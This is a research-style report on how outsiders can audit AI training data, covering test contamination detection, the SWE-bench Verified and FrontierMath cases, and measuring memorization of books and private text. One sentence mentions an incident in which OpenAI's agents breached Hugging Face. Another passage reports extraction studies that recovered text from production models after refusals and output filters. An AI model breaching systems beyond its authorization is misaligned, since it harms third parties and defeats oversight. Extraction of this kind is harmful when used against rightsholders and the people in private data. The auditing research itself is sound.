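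OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, offers a way for auditors to study data without seeing it. A researcher proposes a question, the data's owner approves it, and the researcher receives only the answer. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) describe trials of this approach with companies including Anthropic and the video platform Dailymotion. They conclude that owners can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for turning researchers away.

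The evidence does not yet fully support that conclusion. The Anthropic trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions. Beers and Toner say that scaling the method to the largest models will take significant engineering work. In all the deployments they discuss, the owner could also reject any question, so they want legislation requiring owners to allow important research. Without such a law, a developer could approve a harmless question about the proportion of news articles in its data and refuse one about a particular newspaper.

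In a confidential audit, the public also has to trust auditors whose evidence it can't see, and developers can restrict what those auditors examine. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. The investigation was not about training data, but similar terms could prevent a data auditor from following up an unexpected finding.

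Brundage and colleagues propose that if a developer refuses access without adequate justification, auditors should draw a negative conclusion from the refusal, as financial auditors can. This would put pressure on developers only if regulators, insurers or customers took that conclusion seriously. It would also do little for a regional newspaper editor who wants to know whether a model was trained on her article. She would get an answer only if someone put her question to the auditor and the developer allowed the auditor to share the result.

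### License the data, so that someone else has a record

Rightsholders usually favour licences because they earn money from them. The Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025) makes a commercial argument, listing existing licences and partnerships to illustrate "robust and expanding licensing markets". Licensing could also help auditors, because it creates records that scraping does not.

A company can scrape a website without dealing with its owner. The site's server logs may show that a crawler visited, but not whether the developer kept the pages, and the developer may not have kept good records either. A licence involves a contract with dates and permitted uses, a payment, and a counterparty that knows which files it delivered. If a developer tells an auditor that it has never trained on interviews with private individuals, a newspaper that delivered 10,000 interview transcripts for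 training has good reason to question the claim and documents to support its doubts, while the owner of a scraped blog probably has neither.

Shen and colleagues argue that such a counterparty matters because claims about how a developer obtained its data are difficult to verify from outside. The push to check them may have to come from data vendors, workers or consumers who know that a claim is wrong. They expect regulators enforcing licence terms may also have to rely on complaints from data owners. Owners who don't know that a developer has their data are unlikely to complain.

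However, a delivery record shows only that the developer received the files. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* that a licence states restrictions on the data but does not help anyone track how the data is used. The developer might filter out half of the newspaper's transcripts and turn the rest into practice questions for post-training. To find out, an auditor would need the developer's processing records, which are just as necessary for scraped text.

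Auditors can also find that they are able to trace data only as far as an intermediary. Jia and colleagues write that companies that collect other people's work often remove the information about who made it before selling it. An auditor who has Google's contract with Reddit can trace a set of posts to Reddit, but perhaps not to the people who wrote them. Jia and colleagues also cite an analysis of more than 1,800 datasets, more than 70% of which had omissions in their licence information. Among the datasets that had licences, the error rate was over 50%.

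The most serious objection is that secret contracts help only the companies that sign them. Simon (2024), in *We need clarity about the deals between AI companies and news publishers*, accepts that companies are entitled to keep their terms confidential but argues that this can harm everyone else. Small publishers can't judge whether an offer is fair, and regulators and academics can't assess the benefits and drawbacks of deals they can't read. His concerns are mainly about prices and market power, but the point applies equally to audits. A contract that records the source of every file is no use to an auditor who can't read it. Of the 73 publicly known data deals that Jia and colleagues collected, 57 have no disclosed payment and eight have no named buyer. A seller bound by a confidentiality clause may not be free to tell an auditor that the developer's account is false.

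A court or regulator may be able to demand a copy of a secret contract and question the people who signed it. If a developer scraped a site and kept no log, there is little to demand. Licensing therefore seems most likely to help investigators with legal powers. Public researchers may sometimes be better off with scraped text, because they can search a named version of Common Crawl but not the files a publisher delivered under licence.

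LASST, a legal nonprofit, announced that entertainment trade associations had joined its court brief defending AB 2013. Their support suggests that some rightsholders don't regard private licences as a substitute for public disclosure.

### Factual questions that divide the views

Part of the disagreement is about what people are owed. Someone who believes that writers have a right to know who uses their work will want disclosure even if it never improves a single safety test, and no experiment will change that. Much of the rest depends on questions that evidence can answer:

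1. **How much can auditors infer about the data from the model?** If tests of a model reliably revealed contaminated benchmarks and memorized text, auditors would have less need to see the data. The answer may differ between public text, which auditors can use in their tests, and private text that they have never read.
2. **Does seeing the data change what auditors conclude about behaviour?** Goyal and colleagues mention an experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team with only black-box access did not. The successful team had two advantages, so this comparison alone can't show how much the data contributed.
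3. **Do findings from open-data models apply to closed ones?** If they do, researchers can test their audit methods on Olmo 3 and then use them on frontier models without needing the developers' data. Private material, such as office email, may behave differently from the mostly public text in open datasets.
4. **What can outsiders check with a public summary, and what does publishing it cost?** xAI predicts that competitors will copy the sources it reveals. The summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic are a poor test of this prediction because they name so few private sources.
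5. **Can confidential auditors ask the questions that matter and publish the answers?** A method that works technically may still fail if the developer can veto questions or redact results.
6. **Can anyone follow a licensed document into a training run?** One test would be to choose 100 licensed and 100 scraped documents at random and ask the developer which training stages used each of them. Someone with access to the data would then need to check the answers.

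The table shows what evidence would weaken the case for each approach.

| Approach | Findings that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Tell the public what is in the data | Researchers who have detailed summaries catch no more false claims than researchers without them, or competitors copy disclosed sources and developers stop investing in new ones |
| Test the model and keep the data confidential | Auditors with the data repeatedly find contamination, memorized text or causes of bad behaviour that skilled testers missed |
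| Let vetted auditors inspect the data in confidence | Inspectors reach the same conclusions as testers who never saw the data, or developers regularly block the questions that would expose a problem |
| License the data | Developers can't trace licensed documents any better than scraped ones, or confidentiality clauses keep the records from auditors even when a dispute arises |

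## Can outsiders tell whether test questions were in the training data?

A developer can check for contamination by searching its training data for the test questions, but outsiders have to infer it from the model's behaviour. Their methods can work well on open models, especially when the training data contains several exact copies of a test, but results on closed commercial models have been mostly inconclusive.

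### Searching the data

The usual search looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Suppose the question is "A train leaves Lyon at 9:40 with 212 passengers, of whom 37 get off at Mâcon. How many remain?" With n = 8, the search checks the training data for every eight-word run in the question. A match on "Lyon at 9:40 with 212 passengers, of whom" almost certainly means the data contains a copy of the question.

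A match does not always mean that test questions leaked. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia passages. Training data that includes Wikipedia will contain the passages but may not contain the questions. The search also misses rewritten questions, because paraphrase and translation remove the shared words but keep the meaning (Abbas, Shammaa and Awad, 2026, *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*). To find those, the developer can use software that compares passages by meaning, then have someone read the closest matches. This takes judgement, because people may disagree about whether the train puzzle with new numbers is still the same question.

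Developers search their training data for test questions, but outsiders can't verify the results. Oren and colleagues note that filters have failed because of bugs and that some developers checked only a few selected tests.

### Membership inference on whole tests

Membership inference gives only weak evidence about a single text, as the *OLMo-Detect* results showed. But a test contains hundreds or thousands of questions, so an auditor can combine many weak signals. One method, LLM Dataset Inference, compares the suspect questions with similar questions that cannot have been in the training data. If the suspect questions show clearly stronger signs of membership on average, the auditor concludes that the model was trained on them.

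This only works if the two sets are alike in every other way. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three methods of this kind on 25 models, using cases with known answers. Only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. One method, LLM Dataset Inference, got 28 of 32 right when the seen and unseen texts came from the same source. It did worse on Olmo 2, an earlier open-data model from the makers of Olmo 3. Many tests come with a separate set of practice questions, and the method wrongly reported that all three sizes of Olmo 2 had trained on the practice questions for MMLU (a broad knowledge test) and DROP (a reading test). The comparison set was the official test questions, which may differ from the practice questions in difficulty or style.

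Of the other two methods, one generates its own comparison texts. It got 13 of 18 verdicts right on Olmo 2, but mainly because it answered "no" almost every time. The other, CoDeC, measures whether showing a model some questions from a test helps it predict the rest. It gave similar scores to training texts and to held-out texts from the same source, so it can suggest that a model was trained on similar material, but not that it was trained on a particular set of questions.

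Differences in date and topic also explain why earlier membership-inference results looked better than later ones. If the known training texts are from 2020 and the comparison texts are from 2024, a detector can score well by picking up on recent events or vocabulary. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) tested for this with a classifier that read only the texts and had no access to the model. The classifier separated seen from unseen texts with an AUC of 0.95 when they came from different collections, but its AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.54, about as good as guessing, when they came from a random split of a single collection. A high detection score on texts from different collections is therefore very weak evidence of what the model remembers. With better-matched texts, membership inference on single documents from real pre-training data performs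 close to chance, according to research cited in *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026).

### The ordering test

Oren and colleagues found a method that doesn't need comparison texts. Many tests are published as files with the questions in an arbitrary order. A model that trained on such a file may have learned which question follows which. If it has, it will assign a higher probability to the published order than to other orders, which a model that never saw the file would not be expected to do.

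The auditor calculates how probable the whole file is to the model in its published order, then shuffles the questions 99 times and calculates the probability of each shuffled version. If the model never saw the file, each of the 100 versions is equally likely to come out on top. So if the published order beats all 99 shuffles, the p-value is 1/100, meaning that a result this extreme would occur by chance one time in a hundred. In general, if k of m shuffles beat the published order,

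p = (k + 1) / (m + 1).

If four of the 99 shuffles had done better, p would be 5/100. With m shuffles, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/(m + 1), so very strong evidence would require an impractical number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues avoid this limit by cutting the file into blocks and shuffling the questions within each block. They then test whether the published order consistently does better than the average shuffle across blocks.

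To see how well this works, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on 20 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia, and added each of ten test sets between one and 100 times. The block version detected all seven sets added ten or more times but missed all three added only once. For one set of 1,000 questions with ten copies, the p-value was about two in 100 billion. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

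The ordering test needs the probability of every token in a text that the auditor supplies, and many commercial APIs withhold those probabilities. The published order must also be arbitrary. If a file groups similar questions together, a model that never saw it may still assign the published order a higher probability. Oren and colleagues set aside 14 of MMLU's 57 files because the test flagged them for models that could not have trained on them. The training data must also contain the questions word for word and in their published order, so the test cannot detect questions that a developer has turned into separate exercises.

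Across five open models and eight tests, Oren and colleagues found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for the model Mistral on the science test ARC. But with 38 comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result that low about 4% of the time. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a comparison of models across many languages, reports far more contamination with the same method. It flagged all but one of the models it tested, on tests such as XQuAD. XQuAD asks several questions about each passage, so its published order may not be arbitrary.

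### How much contamination an audit can detect

An audit that finds nothing may mean that the test is clean, or that the audit was too weak to find the leak. Shihab and colleagues work out how to tell the difference. In their analysis, the strength of an audit depends on three quantities:

- α, the share of the test's questions that the model saw in training
- m, the number of questions the auditor checks
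- e, the gap between the average detection scores of seen and unseen questions, measured in standard deviations of the unseen scores

For an 80% chance of detecting a leak, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the auditor needs roughly

m = (2.486 / (α × e))².

If 10% of the questions leaked and e is 0.5, the auditor needs about 2,470 questions. If only 5% leaked, the auditor needs four times as many. Many tests are much smaller. With 500 questions and the same e, an auditor could reliably detect a leak only if it covered at least 22% of the test, or about 110 questions.

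In practice, the formula recommended audits that were too small. Shihab and colleagues split text collections at random, trained small open models further on one half, and kept nine setups that passed their checks for hidden differences. Audits of the recommended size should have detected the leak 80% of the time, but they detected it only 1% to 74% of the time. Choosing the size by simulating the whole audit in advance worked better. Detection rates were then 79% to 92% in eight setups, and in the ninth the simulation correctly gave no recommended size. The researchers also tried a method that gives a guaranteed minimum for the share of leaked questions, but with 512 questions that minimum was always zero.

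To measure e, an auditor needs some questions that were definitely in the training data and similar ones that definitely weren't. Outsiders generally can't get these for a closed model. A developer could provide a few hundred of each without disclosing the rest of its data, but the auditor would have to trust the developer to label them correctly.

### Black-box audits of commercial models

Lau and colleagues designed an audit that doesn't require token probabilities. The auditor gives the model the beginning of a text and asks for the next token, first on its own and then with extracts from three similar texts in the same dataset placed before it. The extracts tend to help the model predict the right token when the text is unfamiliar, but more often disrupt a prediction that was already right when the model has memorized the text. The contamination score is the share of changed predictions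 that changed for the worse.

Only about 10% of positions in a text change, so the researchers check 16 positions per text, chosen from wording the text shares with the extracts. With 100 texts and two requests per position, an audit takes at most 3,200 API calls.

On 11 open models with known training data, the scores separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.952. CoDeC, which uses token probabilities, reached 0.961, and a test of whether the models continued the texts word for word reached 0.732. These figures may be too high, because the unseen datasets were all newer than the models' training data. Lau and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a difference in topic would not easily explain why relevant extracts made predictions worse. That is a reasonable argument for some memorization, but it doesn't show that the method can tell a leaked test from a similar one that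 was not in the training data.

The researchers then tried the audit on five commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 mostly replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, and gave the expected token at only about 1% of positions, so their results were unusable. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, texts that were probably in the training data scored about the same as texts from 2026. MMLU is one of the most widely copied tests, but it scored no higher than the recent texts on any of the five models. This is only weak evidence that developers kept it out, because a strong model predicts most of the text correctly without help, which leaves few predictions that can change.

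The method also requires the auditor to write the start of the model's reply, which some providers no longer allow for newer models. Like withholding token probabilities, this restricts access to the model and would limit audits even if all the training data were public.

### Comparing old and new tests

Auditors can also compare a model's score on a published test with its score on newly written questions. If a model drops from 85% to 70% on questions of similar difficulty while other models drop by three points, contamination is a likely explanation. This method needs only ordinary access to the model, and it can detect contamination even when the model doesn't reproduce the test questions word for word. However, it is difficult to make the new questions as hard as the originals.

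First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, uses only new problems. It tested five systems on ten problems in early October 2026 and published the problems and human solutions on October 14. GPT-6 Astra answered seven correctly. The model could hardly have learned the solutions from public sources, so its score is much better evidence of ability than a similar score on an old test.

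A system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, made major errors on every problem. Reviewers judged it generally less capable than the leading model of December 2025, which was about ten months old. On general AI benchmarks, open-weight models had lagged closed ones by only about four months. Training on public tests could explain the difference, but so could a real weakness in research mathematics, and First Proof doesn't claim that contamination was the cause.

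Even unsolved problems don't rule out contamination. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 problems that were open as of August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. They write that fixed problems and budgets don't remove the risk of contamination, because part of a solution may already exist in the literature. Running a new test through a developer's API also gives the developer the questions, so the auditor then depends on the terms that govern training on customers' inputs.

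### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of programming ability from 2024 until early 2026. OpenAI created it by having software engineers review 1,699 tasks from an older test and keep 500. Each task gives the model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code from before the fix. The model has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. The bug reports and the human-written fixes are public, and many AI developers train on these projects' code.

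On February 23, 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which led the company to question the tasks. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of those tasks. For example, some hidden tests required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned.

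These faults helped to expose contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 or 4.2 of Django, the software used in the task. This information probably came from Django's release notes or later code.

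OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Because GPT-5 had the correct fix, another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description. Gemini gave the exact line numbers of one change.

This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks. It doesn't show how many of the 500 leaked, or how many points each model gained from the leaks. OpenAI could have searched its training data to count the leaks for GPT-5.2, but it reported no such search in its explanation. Outsiders could repeat most of the questioning because the tasks are public. Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. The same kind of questioning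 found fewer and milder leaks there, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

### FrontierMath

The leaks from SWE-bench Verified did not require a private deal. A private deal did cover FrontierMath itself, a test of advanced mathematics that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Epoch AI kept nearly all the problems secret, which protects a test from web crawlers, but OpenAI had paid for them.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI may test any model and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else. Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested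 before the benchmark's November announcement but received only ahead of the announcement of o3, the OpenAI model that set a record on the test. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote in a reply to the online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's reported score was accurate. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, he added that Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the 50 held-out problems. That set was still unfinished, and the economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called the messaging about it muddled because an Epoch AI official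 had earlier suggested that it already existed.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. Comparing its scores on the 50 held-out problems and the other 250 would help, but would reveal only a large effect. If a model could solve about half the problems in each set, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 15 percentage points. OpenAI could also have hired mathematicians to solve the 50 problems, since it would have the questions.

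Epoch AI has since expanded and corrected the test, which now has 338 problems, and states that OpenAI has "exclusive access to a subset". Exclusivity matters more here than in most training-data deals. Other developers can't prepare with the same problems, which makes their scores harder to compare with OpenAI's. Other auditors need permission to get the private questions, and without it they can't use those questions to check any model for contamination.

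### What private data adds to the problem

Most of these difficulties would remain even if developers trained only on public text. Tests would still be small, and companies could still withhold token probabilities. Private data mainly makes it harder to find the source of a leak and to notice rewritten questions.

A public test can get into a private corpus in several ways. An engineer might paste a bug report from SWE-bench Verified into a Slack channel, and an AI developer might later buy the company's archive. A user might ask a chatbot to explain an MMLU question. If the wording is unchanged, an auditor can test the model just as well as if the text had come from the web, because the auditor has the questions. But the auditor can't search the Slack archive for the source of the leak the way they could search Common Crawl.

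Rewritten questions are harder to detect than exact copies. Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on SQuAD questions in different forms, with four copies of each, and compared it with a model that had not seen them. Exact copies raised the detection signal by 1.01 standard deviations and paraphrases by 0.70. By their formula, an auditor would need about twice as many questions to detect the paraphrases. This comparison is approximate because only 138 of the 200 paraphrases passed a quality check. Copies with the words in scrambled order raised the signal by 0.44, and answers without the questions left no detectable trace.

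Translating test questions can hide a leak. Abbas and colleagues trained four small open models on MMLU test questions translated into Arabic, then tested them in English. Accuracy rose for all four, with the largest gain from 58% to 69%. Min-K%++, a standard membership-inference method, detected the leak no better than chance in any of the models. Another check, which tests whether a model remembers an answer's position among the options, gave a clear signal for one model at higher levels of contamination but no consistent signal for the others. These models trained directly on large numbers of translated questions, so a few stray copies in pre-training data would probably have a much smaller effect.

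Direct training on rewritten test questions seems most likely to happen with commissioned data. A developer might ask a supplier for tasks similar to SWE-bench Verified, and the supplier might just change the names and numbers in the existing tasks. The developer might not know, and a word-for-word search would miss the rewritten tasks. There is no public evidence of how often this happens. To find out, an auditor would need the developer to search its purchased and commissioned data, as well as its web crawls, for questions that match in meaning as well as wording.

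## Can outsiders measure memorization of text they do not have?

The usual test for memorization checks whether a model continues a passage word for word, so the tester must already have the text. Auditors looking for leaked test questions have the questions, and anyone with a copy of a novel can test for that novel. Hardly anyone outside the developer can do the same for a failed company's emails or another person's chats. The main exception is an archive whose owner planted recognisable passages in it before selling it.

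### The standard test

Researchers usually take 100 tokens of known text, give the model the first 50, and compare its continuation with the last 50. The method grew out of work by Nicholas Carlini and others in 2021 and 2022. Google and Meta have since reported results from such tests when releasing models, as Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*.

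Fifty tokens is about 37 words, long enough to make a coincidental match very unlikely. Even if a model gave the correct next token a 90% chance at every step, it would get all 50 right only about 0.5% of the time (0.9 to the power of 50). It would rarely assign probabilities that high to ordinary prose it had never seen.

Shorter matches are much weaker evidence of memorization. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested Olmo 2 on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its training. With ten-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones, so predictable wording accounted for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. With 50-token continuations, it reproduced 0.74% of the training passages and only one of the later ones, which turned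 out to have been in the training data.

As with contamination, a sound measurement needs similar text that the model has definitely not seen. Without this comparison, a study can produce dramatic results. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and two other models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this figure is invalid. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* counted any run of five matching words, pooled over 100 outputs for each excerpt. It also gave the models summaries of the passages, which could supply much of the wording. It did not apply the same measure to books published after the models' training.

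The study reported 20–51% coverage for 24 of its 243 combinations of book and model, even though no single output in those 24 matched its excerpt for more than 20 words in a row. Cooper accepts that the study's longest matches, of up to about 460 words, show memorization. He is not a neutral party, because he co-wrote the book studies described below, which use stricter measures. But anyone can check the objection against the study's published code.

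### Repeated attempts

A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different continuations. If one attempt reproduces a passage with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The probability that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.01 and n = 100, the chance of seeing the passage at least once is about 63%. A tester would need 299 attempts for a 95% chance.

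Hayes and colleagues used this calculation to show that a single yes-or-no attempt misses memorized text. In the standard test, the model always picks the most likely next token. For one passage, the open model Pythia 12B got the first 36 tokens right, but it ranked the correct 37th token second, and its output no longer matched the passage after that. When the model instead picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, it had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the whole passage, so a user would need about six attempts on average.

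A tester who can see token probabilities can calculate p, the chance that one attempt reproduces the text, by multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens. This works without repeated attempts, even if p is tiny. With only black-box access, the tester has to count successes instead. If 100 attempts all fail, p could still be as high as 3%, which is a lot for a product with millions of users, because at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of 100 failures in a row.

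### How much of a book a model retains

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of almost 200,000 books that several developers used for training. They split each book into overlapping passages and counted text as recovered if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of reproducing it. Most models had memorized little of most books.

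Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. It had memorized about 96% of the first Harry Potter book, nearly all of *1984*, 49% of *The Alchemist* and about 12.5% of *Beloved*. The researchers also got it to generate a nearly exact copy of the entire Harry Potter book. But they recovered less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who had sued Meta over its use of his books. The model's average recovery rate across random passages from Books3 was only about 0.6%, which hides these differences between books. If a developer told an auditor that its model reproduced 0.6% of a purchased archive, the model could still have memorized some documents in full.

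In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only nearly word-for-word passages of at least 100 words. The table shows how much of the first Harry Potter book they recovered.

| Model | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
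| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

They also recovered more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but most of their other runs yielded 10% or less. They recovered nothing from a novel published after the models' training, which supports the method. The settings differed between models, and most figures come from the most successful run, so the figures do not show which model memorizes most. All four models are now more than a year old, and the figures may not apply to their successors.

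Both teams had copies of the books, but a match shows only that a model has learned the words, not where it got them. Microsoft's Phi 4 was not trained on complete copyrighted books, but Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found that it could reproduce several passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The passages were widely copied quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Likewise, a match on a widely copied news article cannot show whether the developer used a licensed file or a scraped copy.

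### Why a failed test proves little

A model may fail to reproduce a passage because the passage was not in its training data, because the passage was there but the model did not memorize it, or because the model memorized it but is very unlikely to output it.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues measured how much text falls into the last group. They compared Llama 3.1 70B's predictions for *The Da Vinci Code* with its predictions for a newer book by the same author, which the model could not have seen. They counted a passage of the older book as memorized if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage in the newer one, after removing quotations the model might have seen elsewhere. By this measure, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3% of the book was in passages that the model would be expected to reproduce within 100,000 attempts. Some of the other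 memorized passages would take around 3 × 10²¹ attempts, far too many to run in practice.

Whether a hard-to-extract passage matters depends on the purpose of the audit. A passage that would take longer than the age of the universe to appear poses little threat to an employee worried that strangers will see her messages, at least under the same test conditions. It could matter a great deal to a court deciding whether the model's weights contain a copy of a book. A black-box tester would miss such a passage, but a tester with access to token probabilities could find it.

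The result also depends on how much text the tester supplies. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues recovered about 12.5% of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80% with 800 tokens. A tester who has only a short quotation may therefore find much less memorized text than one who has the whole document.

Commercial products add another obstacle because developers train models to refuse some requests to reproduce text, and some also filter the output before users see it. Ahmed and colleagues recovered about 3,200 words of Harry Potter from GPT-4.1, all from the first chapter, before it refused to continue. A more intensive procedure recovered more, so the model had memorized at least some of the text it had refused to produce. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty reply with a link to Google's documentation on preventing the recitation of copyrighted material. A tester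 who sees this notice can tell that the output was filtered. If a filter replaced the passage with a paraphrase without notice, the tester might conclude that the model had never memorized it.

Filters can protect rightsholders and the people mentioned in private data, but they do not remove anything from the model's weights. To measure what the model has retained, an auditor needs to test it without the filters, preferably with access to token probabilities. The developer can provide this access without showing the auditor any training data, but the auditor still needs text to test the model on.

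### Archives and chats that outsiders have never read

Suppose Google trains a model on the emails it bought from Spirit Airlines, and an auditor wants to know whether the model has memorized any of them. Without a copy of the emails, the auditor can't prompt the model with their opening lines or compare its answers with the originals. The auditor could ask for typical airline emails and look for realistic details. But if the model wrote that the crew of a delayed flight should collect the keys from a named supervisor, the message might be real or made up.

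Earlier researchers partly avoided this problem by using public text. In 2023, a team led by Milad Nasr got ChatGPT to output long passages without first choosing which ones to look for. But as Ahmed and colleagues explain, the team then had to match the output against a large collection of text that was probably similar to the training data. Auditors can build such a collection from the web, but they can't do the same for company emails that were sold in confidence.

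Even a former employee who kept her own emails might not have the exact text used in training. The contractor removing personal data from Spirit's archive may replace names and other details, so her copy could differ from Google's in every other sentence. A test that allowed for small differences would help, but she would not know which words the contractor changed.

The need to have the text also protects privacy. The black-box audit by Lau and colleagues works only for someone who already has the document, and they point out that it therefore cannot be used to extract unknown personal information. A method that let auditors recover emails they had never seen could let criminals do the same.

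The table shows who is likely to have the original of each kind of text, and where they could find similar text that the model has not seen.

| Text | Who can test with the original | Possible comparison text |
|---|---|---|
| A published book | Anyone with a copy | A newer book by the same author |
| A newspaper's subscriber archive | The newspaper, and subscribers for the articles they can read | Articles published after the model's training |
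| A failed company's emails | The buyer, the seller if it kept a copy, and employees for messages they saved | Emails left out of the sale |
| Conversations with a chatbot | The developer, and each user for their own chats | Chats that the developer was not allowed to use |
| Commissioned expert answers | The developer, the supplier and perhaps the expert | Answers that the supplier never delivered |

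Whether outsiders can measure memorization depends more on whether the text was ever published than on whether its licence is exclusive. Anyone can buy an exclusively licensed novel from a bookshop and test a model on it.

Auditors could ask volunteers to donate their chats, or former employees to donate their emails. They could then test whether the model had memorized any of the donated texts, but volunteers might not be typical, and auditors would learn little about whether it had memorized other people's texts.

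### What controlled experiments suggest about private data

Auditors who cannot test a private archive directly can at least learn what kinds of text models tend to memorize. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on ordinary web text with added book passages, biographies, chats and test questions. They randomly chose how many times each added text appeared, from 0 to 256, so they could measure the effect of repetition separately from the effect of simple or predictable wording.

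Models memorized texts better when the training data contained more copies, and the larger model memorized them from fewer copies than the smaller one. When the total training text increased from 100 billion to 500 billion tokens, models memorized a text less well from the same number of copies. The finished model had not memorized texts that the researchers added only during the first quarter of training. Texts added only in the last quarter were easier to extract than texts spread throughout training.

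These findings suggest that a model is unlikely to memorize word for word an email that appears once among trillions of tokens of pre-training text. It is more likely to memorize an email signature, a standard disclaimer, or a message that dozens of people quoted in their replies. Commissioned material could be at greater risk of memorization if developers use it late in training and repeat it several times. But *Hubble* did not test post-training, and its models are much smaller than frontier models, so auditors cannot use its results to determine a memorization rate for Spirit's emails. To make even a rough estimate, they would need to know how many copies the training data contained and when in training the developer used them.

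The experiments also show how much a word-for-word test can miss. Wei and colleagues found that four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably improved the 8-billion-weight model's predictions of it, but their word-for-word test showed no effect until there were 16 copies.

Models trained on paraphrased biographies could also supply facts about the people in them, so checking whether a model can complete the original sentences would understate the privacy risk. The 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens could identify missing personal details with nearly 100% accuracy when its training data included 16 copies of a biography and the tester already knew most of the other details. Its accuracy was much lower when the tester knew only the person's name.

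Chats were harder to exploit. After training on 64 copies, the same model could match a description of a person to the right username 34% of the time, against 10% for guessing. When given the username and asked for the description, it did little better than chance. The model's success at matching descriptions to usernames might still worry chatbot users, because it learned something about people that the chats did not state directly. But few users' conversations are likely to appear 64 times in the training data, unless the developer makes many passes over them.

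### What data owners can do before a sale

Owners can test their own text if they keep a copy and the contract allows it. The regional newspaper with 10,000 unpublished interviews could check whether a developer's model continues them word for word, or give some of them to an auditor. It could make the test much stronger by withholding 500 randomly chosen interviews from the delivery. These would come from the same reporters and years as the rest, so they would make a better comparison than a newer book does for an older one. The newspaper would lose the income from those 500 interviews, and the test would not work if the developer obtained them some other way.

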